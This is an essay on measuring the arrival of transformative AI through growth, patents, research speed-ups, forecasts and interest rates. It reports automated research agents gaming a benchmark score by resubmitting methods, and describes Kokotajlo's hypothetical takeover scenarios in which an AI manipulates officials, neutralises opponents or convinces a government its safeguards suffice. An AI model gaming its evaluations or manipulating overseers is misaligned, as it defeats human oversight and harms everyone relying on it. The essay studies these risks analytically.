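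In Fort and colleagues' figures for 2012–2017, patents accounted for about two percentage points of sales growth over five years. Doubling that contribution would add another two points, or about 0.4 points a year. The "everything else" column changed by at least two points between every pair of neighbouring periods, so ordinary economic ups and downs could easily hide the gain. This calculation may well understate the gain, because it leaves out the benefits to other firms, which are usually the largest effects of a new technology.

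A threshold on GDP or TFP could therefore miss a surge of ideas for years. Counting ideas as Bloom and colleagues do wouldn't help, because they infer the number of ideas from productivity growth. Their count can't rise before productivity does. Patents are counted independently of productivity, but they could cross a threshold while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

Patents are also a slow measure. The patent office takes 2.6 years on average to grant a patent, and it grants about 90% of successful applications within five years. Fort and colleagues then wait another five years to see how often other firms cite each patent. A nearly complete count of the important patents that inventors apply for in 2026 would not be ready until about 2036.

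## Can faster research serve as the measure?

Patents take years to count, and productivity may take even longer to respond to new ideas. Defining the transition by AI's effect on research would avoid both delays. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* focuses on AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He calls it PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), and it could be one system or many.

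Karnofsky's 2016 definition had a clause about science, but it still required the resulting technology to transform the world. PASTA focuses on the research itself, which comes earlier and could drive everything after it. That includes the feedback between ideas and output on which Davidson bases his case for explosive growth.

A narrower measure is the speed of AI research alone. If AI systems can improve AI, they may speed up their own development before they speed up anything else. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the AI company expects this may happen sooner than most people think.

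PASTA does not specify how much faster science has to become. Machines could take over every research task and still hardly speed up science if they were barely cheaper than the people they replaced. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore counts AI as transformative only if it makes progress ten times faster. He chose that threshold for much the same reason that Cotra chose a tenfold rise in output growth.

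### Three times the ideas, ten times the researchers

Research productivity, the ratio of idea growth to researchers that Bloom and colleagues found to be falling, is a confusing measure once AI does some of the research. Suppose AI adds the equivalent of nine researchers for every human in a field, and ideas grow three times as fast as before. Productivity per human has tripled, but the field now has ten times as many effective researchers, so productivity per effective researcher has fallen to 0.3 of its old level.

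Bloom and colleagues' own method gives another answer, because they measure research effort by dividing research spending by wages. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour to run each AI agent. At those rates, nine agents cost about $36 an hour and count as about 0.24 of a human researcher.

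| How to count research effort | Effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | Unchanged | 3 times as high |
| Spending divided by researchers' pay | 1.24 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| Humans plus AI researcher-equivalents | 10 times as high | 0.3 times as high |

In every row, the arithmetic is right and ideas arrive three times as fast. That speed matters more in judging whether a transition has begun than the effort behind it does.

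A research speed-up is a field's pace with AI divided by the pace it would have had without AI. Calculating it doesn't require counting researchers, but someone has to estimate the pace without AI. If a field using AI triples its pace but would have doubled it anyway by hiring more people, the speed-up is 1.5 instead of 3.

Nobody can say how many times faster AI made a job that no one would have attempted without it, because there is no earlier completion time to compare with. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, mentions software migrations that the company's engineers could not feasibly have done without the new model.

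### Hours saved

Controlled trials provide the missing comparison, though only for single tasks. In early 2025 METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they already planned to do. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

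METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% in particular contexts.

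These figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, so the trial missed some of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. METR considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning it. Trials like this get harder to run as AI improves, which is a serious drawback in a measure meant to detect a transition.

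Saved hours can also overstate progress. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work rose only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. People use some of the saved time for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered.

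Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Eight times the code

AI companies have other data, and figures from a single company differ enormously. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products. Anthropic calculates that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

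Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates what eight times the code means for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model,

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5,

so eight times the code raises a researcher's output by √8, or 2.83 times.

The estimated gain in research output barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If other work were a severe bottleneck, researchers would move most of their time to it. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to have made coding more than 20 times faster, and the time saved would still raise their research output 2.75-fold.

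The gain in output depends more on what the extra code is worth. Developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the gain falls to about twofold. Kwa estimates roughly 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree.

A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done doesn't make the whole field move 2.5 times as fast, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

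overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

With computing power held fixed, making researchers 2.83 times as productive raises the overall pace of research by a factor of 1.77. Researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, which Anthropic uses as a threshold. They would have to be 66 times as productive to reach Benjamin Jones's standard of a tenfold speed-up.

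| What someone measured or estimated at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of new code written by AI, May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Output by staff's own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
| Output per researcher, Kwa's estimate | About 2.5 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress, Kwa's simplest model | About 1.8 times |
| Overall pace of AI progress, Anthropic's view in April 2026 | "Well short of" 2 times |

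Only the last two rows are research speed-ups. Anthropic has not published the method behind its own figure, so outsiders can't check it. Kwa's model shows that eight times the code is compatible with less than twice the progress.

### Experiments without a human researcher

The figures so far concern people who use AI. Chen and colleagues tested AI agents that do research by themselves on how to make AI models behave as their developers intend. They chose ten common failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and used the scores to plan their next attempts.

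For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on one of the failures each spent up to eight hours writing a proposal. They covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting the chips that trained the models, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

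The comparison favours the agents because the humans had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues accept this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

The experiment also covers only one stage of research. People had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, and the agents searched for methods that scored well. Much research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A measure that counted this work would show research speeding up even when the research had gone wrong. Even when the agents had clear scores to aim for, Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of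 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a nearly ideal case for a measure based on research speed. It needs no laboratory, and programs such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. In 2026, AI transformed what mathematicians could prove.

In August OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of them. On 6 October OpenAI released another 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) calls that day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz,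 had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner in November asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure. He learned the next morning that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean.

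The American economy, meanwhile, grew at an ordinary pace in the third quarter, which includes the August results. Growth was far below every proposed threshold for output. Fourth-quarter GDP figures aren't out yet, but there is no reason to expect these proofs to affect them. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use throughout signal processing. It broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but by his rough figure for the new running time, it would save less than a billionth of the work on a billion data points.

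He expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas, which may take a while. When OpenAI released the results, hardly any human understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz could not read the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture without AI's help, and called its central construction "alien craziness".

The size of the speed-up therefore depends on what mathematics is supposed to produce. The speed-up was enormous if measured by the number of theorems proved. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the real product is clarity and understanding, and the speed-up had barely begun by that standard. But human understanding might stop limiting the speed-up if people also let AI systems interpret and apply the proofs.

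A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Calculating a speed-up would require knowing how many problems AI had attempted and how soon people would have solved them without it.

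Still, many people once said they would treat this kind of event as decisive. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI started solving famous mathematical problems. If the threshold were a tenfold speed-up in any one science, the world would arguably have crossed it in October 2026, though it clearly hadn't yet met Karnofsky's original definition.

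### Experiments, approval and adoption

Most sciences are less suited to AI than mathematics. Benjamin Jones argues that the speed-up in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. In his main example, the largest possible speed-up for a given research budget is

1 ÷ *h*²,

where *h* is the share of today's budget that goes on tasks AI can't do. This is the bottleneck from the housing example, in a version that lets money and people move to the slow tasks. About two-thirds of research spending pays for people, and the rest pays for equipment, materials and buildings.

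| What AI does with unlimited skill | Share of budget left over (*h*) | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what equipment and materials do now | 5/6 | 1.4 times |
| Everything equipment and materials do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| That, plus a quarter of human research tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| That, plus half of human research tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| That, plus 90% of human research tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

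A tenfold speed-up therefore depends more on how many research tasks AI takes over than on how well it does a few of them. It is impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of human research tasks, even if AI excels at the tasks it does. If AI takes over 80%, AI and other research machines would need to become only about ten times as productive.

Drug development shows why some research tasks are hard for AI to speed up. Researchers have to test a compound in cells, then in animals, then in people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, contributed to a Nobel Prize, but Benjamin Jones thinks it hasn't sped up drug design as a whole very much. In their summary of his paper, Agrawal and colleagues list physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption as limits that would remain even with unlimited intelligence.

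His formula assumes fairly strong bottlenecks. He takes their strength from a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how the abilities of team members combine, and machines may combine differently. The formula also assumes a fixed list of research tasks. Agrawal and colleagues point to work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who think algorithms could change how science is done by turning researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses. An AI that could accurately predict the results of most experiments would make many of them unnecessary.

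A second set of bottlenecks comes between research and the economy. If a few fields advance ten times faster and the rest don't, the slow fields hold back overall productivity, just as slow tasks hold back a single field. Similarly, a cure for cancer would add only a limited number of years to average lifespan if heart disease and dementia remained.

A tenfold threshold could also miss changes that historians would consider enormous. Benjamin Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with growth of 2.6%, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. After 150 years, living standards would be about 15 times today's level at the slower rate and nearly 50 times at the faster one.

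### Does AI research have fewer limits?

Benjamin Jones accepts that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research looks similar because it needs no patients, most of its experiments need no regulator's approval, and a company can use its own discoveries immediately. This similarity is the best argument for watching AI research in particular.

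But AI research does need experiments, which use computing power. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many ideas because each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. The researchers warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, so testing a remedy would take far longer. Capabilities may then improve faster than safety, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

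Researchers disagree about how far computing power limits progress. In Greenblatt's formula, enough extra research labour can produce any speed-up. If computing accounts for 45% of research costs and bottlenecks are as strong as in Benjamin Jones's example, the maximum speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.45², or about five times. Better methods could raise that limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, as they already do for training new models.

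In the autumn of 2026, AI did not yet meet Karnofsky's standard in AI research itself. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged the models it released in September to be well below its human researchers and engineers. METR (2026) found the successor to those models, Claude Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

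Measuring how much faster AI research is moving requires a unit of AI progress, and there is no obvious one. Researchers have often used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but it misses the gains from training models to reason. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) instead uses a hypothetical panel of experts who judge one model's economic value relative to another's. That is probably a better unit, but it requires valuing AI's output, which a measure based on research was supposed to avoid.

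## Which measure should forecasts use?

An investor who asks when AI will transform the world probably wants to know when output will surge, while someone trying to prevent a catastrophe wants to know how much time is left to do so. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that forecasters worried about catastrophe had been predicting the date of the wrong event, because people could lose control of the future while the economy was still growing at its usual pace.

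### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come when a dangerous system finishes training, or years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. He expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Each would require certain capabilities, which would then take time to have their effect. The two events would happen at about the same time only if the required capabilities and the delays were similar, and Kokotajlo sees no particular reason to expect that. He compares using GDP trends to predict AI with using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

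He lists several ways the point of no return could come first. Some depend on cost. New capabilities tend to appear in very expensive systems, and AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can speed up the whole economy. But a system that secretly directed a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Others depend on time. Companies would need years to design and test robots and build the factories to make them, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. The forum version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI out of most industries until it is powerful enough to get around the rules.

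An AI system with bad goals might not have to conquer anything. Kokotajlo thinks it could be enough for the system to persuade officials to keep ignoring the people warning about such systems, who in 2020 were a small group of researchers. If the system came from a faulty safety method, it would only have to support the respected people who already believed the method worked.

Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios don't require an AI with its own goals. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use its latest AI to win the argument about them, or persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on what to do. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that growth stayed ordinary. Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than enriching the world. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already cause one, while none could noticeably speed up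 world economic growth, which he defines as raising it to 9% a year or more.

A long list of possible stories doesn't show how likely they are, and Kokotajlo accepts that growth might well come first. He considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than ways to cause a disaster. He replies that growth would speed up only once AI had taken over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI could probably do the tasks needed for at least one kind of disaster. This argument depends on the 30% figure, which is a guess.

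In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett points out that a new technology can slow growth at first, much as in the productivity J-curve, so output could dip in the years that matter most. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expects growth to accelerate first. He thinks AI will shorten product development so much that companies can put each generation of AI to work in the months or years before a much better one exists. Most of the disagreement depends on that claim, which nobody has tested on the scale of a whole economy.

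### Europe in 1700

Kokotajlo also cites a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. By then, other peoples could do little to change which cultures would shape the world. Yet world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten or a hundred times the speed, something comparable to the colonial conquests might happen before growth accelerates.

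One reader replied that the world average doesn't show what was happening in Europe. Britain's population was growing by about 0.14% a year before 1700, which was very fast for the time. At that rate, the world's population would have grown roughly 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and said that the precedent now seemed weaker to him. Crafts's figures fit the reader's view, since British output after 1700 grew several times as fast as world output had before then. But they start too late to settle the question, because Europeans already ruled most of the Americas by 1700.

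Leading countries are a sensible choice for AI as well. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If its growth jumped from 3% to 12% and growth elsewhere stayed at 3%, world growth would rise only to about 5%. American GDP growth would therefore cross a forecast's threshold years before world growth did. But a forecast about American GDP would still miss a point of no return that came before any country's output had responded.

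Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on the analogy. For instance, it isn't clear what in the history of colonialism would correspond to an AI system that turns against its makers.

### Fast growth after a slow takeoff

Christiano's test calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo would rather ask what the world is like in the period before the first possible point of no return. He calls a takeoff slower the more of these conditions hold:

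- Smaller failures have given people a chance to learn.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, and aren't all copies of one model.
- Many people are alarmed about AI.
- Several projects are near the front, not just one or two.
- The world has already become strange, with important changes happening fast.

Kokotajlo tells two stories to show that the two definitions can conflict. In one, companies invent robots and other profitable machines but take years to deploy them widely. By the time anyone builds a truly dangerous system, people have seen plenty of small failures and are thoroughly alarmed. That system then quickly neutralises its opponents, and research speeds up so much that output growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year with no period at around 30%. This takeoff would be slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's test.

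In the other story, a government requisitions the country's largest computing centres and works with a technology company to build human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much for ordinary work, but it is good at predicting people and soon persuades the government that its safeguards are sufficient. The point of no return passes with little warning. The economy then speeds up gradually because the system is expensive and still restricted, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test.

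Both stories are invented, so they show only that the definitions can give different results. The bigger difficulty is that Kokotajlo's definition has no clear rule for deciding whether its conditions hold, such as how many small failures are enough or how alarmed people have to be. He accepts this and prefers an imprecise definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable for planning research but works less well for forecasting, because people can't learn much from a forecast if they can't agree on whether it came true.

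Kokotajlo suggests that the stock-market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better proxy than world output. It changes daily and reflects what investors expect, but it also depends on competition, interest rates and fashion. Another short essay, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, raises the concern that governments could keep very capable AI out of housing and medicine. It also raises the question of which metrics would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of people in each occupation would have shown this, and forecasters could use the same measure for AI if the question named the occupations in advance.

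### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's later work on takeoff speed for Open Philanthropy offers a more precise alternative, the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in a base year. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

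Davidson's estimates, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, depend on which tasks he counts:

| Time from 20% of tasks to all of them | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% | – |
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Takeoff looks slower in the last column because he expects AI to reach 20% of research tasks before it reaches 20% of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's work, it is already speeding up its own development.

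He distinguishes what AI could do from what people let it do. Going from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them might take about three years. If the AI is safe, going from actual use in 20% of tasks to use in more than 95% might take about ten years, because firms adapt slowly, workers resist, and people will be cautious about handing over important decisions. If the AI isn't safe, he expects its impact to arrive more suddenly than its abilities did.

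Davidson also used his framework to roughly estimate the risk that worries Kokotajlo. Human workers earn about half of the world's $100 trillion of output, so AI that did 6% of their cognitive work would be worth around $3 trillion a year. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reached that level. He thought AI would probably have to manage more than 60% of cognitive tasks to be that dangerous, and that companies would be training it to earn money rather than to seize power. He described the 15% as especially shaky, but a chance that high of missing the event altogether is a serious defect in a measure.

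Like Cotra's definition, the task-based measure describes a hypothetical. If no accounting firm has tried to hand its audits to AI, someone has to judge whether one could have done so at a profit. The 20% starting point may also mean little, because AI might pass it by being extremely good at a few kinds of work. Similarly, machines have probably taken over most of the tasks of 1700 without coming close to doing the rest.

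### Capable machines and ordinary growth

The choice of measure can greatly change a forecast, and the clearest example is the survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts the institute contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than the rest, and the institute partly corrected for this by weighting their answers.

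Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

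The survey then asked for average growth over five-year periods, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Group | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | GDP growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
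| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI that outperformed people at most tasks, at no greater cost, would arguably meet the jobs and wages clause in Karnofsky's definition. By that standard, the average economist gives transformative AI a 14% chance of arriving by 2030. But even if it arrives by then, the median economist expects the economy to be growing two decades later at about a ninth of Davidson's 30% threshold.

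Using total factor productivity gives a third answer. Economists expect it to grow by 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s, compared with about 1% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, they expect 2.5% by the late 2040s. That is 2.8 times the long-run American average, just short of the three to five times that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition requires. The same forecast would meet the definition if the baseline were slightly lower.

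The economists mostly explained their modest forecasts by how slowly earlier technologies had produced economic gains. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. A typical economist gave a wide range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, from 1% to 7%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, some of the people who forecast the highest growth doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure. They wondered whether it would include production in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

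### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist who collects forecasts of AI's effect on growth, concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will get. The Forecasting Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the spread in economists' answers. For GDP growth in the years to 2030, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | Share |
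|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore matters about fifty times as much as disagreement about its abilities, but both matter much less than each economist's own uncertainty.

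The method probably exaggerates the contrast. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different machines, and any resulting difference in their forecasts is counted as economic disagreement. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of them will happen counts as economic too. By a rough estimate from the published forecasts, this accounts for only about two of the 16 points. A more serious limitation is that few participants held the extreme views common among AI insiders. The survey's website also showed historical growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past rates.

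Other evidence supports the institute's reading, at least for economists. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% much more reasonable. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two debaters both assume that AI has spread through most of the economy, but one puts the chance of explosive growth at 65% and the other at 10–20%. Asterisk's later essay *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps start from different beliefs about how the world changes, and that arguments about AI do little to shift those beliefs.

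A single forecast of GDP growth does not separate what the forecaster expects of AI from what they expect of the economy. Someone who correctly predicts 3% growth may have been right about both, or wrong about both in ways that cancelled out. It is better to ask forecasters for the probability that AI reaches a given ability by a given date, and then for the growth they expect if it does.

### Dates for AGI

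Questions about ability have their own problems, starting with how to define that ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a separate panel's answers from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

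The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Once the 20% chance of no AGI this century is included, the experts' answers imply even odds only in the late 2050s, though readers could easily take the 2050 date to mean even odds by 2050.

The same panel placed AI on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where electricity rates 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. This is close to Karnofsky's original comparison because it compares AI with past changes directly, without relying on a statistic. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040, but their dates for AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture without being able to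 do every office job.

| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040? | Experts, spring 2026 | 35% |
| Will AGI exist by 2039? | The same experts | About 20% |
| Will AI surpass people at most tasks by 2030? | Economists, winter 2025–26 | 14% |
| How fast will American GDP grow in 2045–2049 if it does? | The same economists | 3.5% a year |

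Narrower milestones give quicker feedback. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Forecasters learned within weeks that they had probably been too cautious, whereas a forecast of GDP in 2050 will take much longer to check.

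Reaching a narrow milestone may be weak evidence about anything else. Kokotajlo's group tries to choose one with wider consequences, the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is based on a company's choice rather than a list of tasks, but nobody will observe that choice unless a company has to make it.

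People also disagree about ability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Neither thinks the gap is very large. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so a forecast can depend more on which event is being dated than on which expert is making it.

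Forecasts of AI ability also change much more than forecasts of growth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks prominent forecasters. In 2025, most of them moved their dates for AGI later, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Mainstream growth forecasts barely reflected the excitement. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) found that its 32 panellists expected American GDP to grow 2.1% to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029.

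### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets produce a growth forecast without anyone having to run a survey. The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation, and in standard theory it rises with expected growth. People who expect to be much richer next year would rather spend now than save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest version,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person,

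where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1, growth of 2% goes with a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% with a rate of 31%.

Long-term bonds make this useful for forecasting, because their yields roughly average the short-term rates that investors expect. Suppose investors expect ten more years of 2% growth and then twenty years of 30%. The real yield on a thirty-year bond should be about 22% today, even though the faster growth is a decade away.

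Fear of disaster would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 10% chance each year that everyone dies would add about ten percentage points. For someone with Kokotajlo's concerns, this gives rates an advantage over GDP, since they could rise in anticipation of a catastrophe that would never show up in output. But we couldn't tell from a high rate alone whether investors expected a boom or a disaster.

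Real yields on long American government bonds have been far below such levels for decades, so investors as a group don't seem to expect either. Low yields are good evidence of what investors believe, but weaker evidence of what AI will do. An investor who disagreed could bet against long-term bonds, which should make yields more accurate, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which would lower interest rates just as output is about to grow rapidly. Government borrowing and the construction of data centres raise rates.

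### Writing a question that someone can settle

People betting their own money have had to decide exactly what counts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August agreement in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. MacAskill's side should profit on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

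The bet's terms specify where growth is measured, and they use output per person, so a wave of immigration couldn't decide the outcome. They also measure growth from the previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu's definition does.

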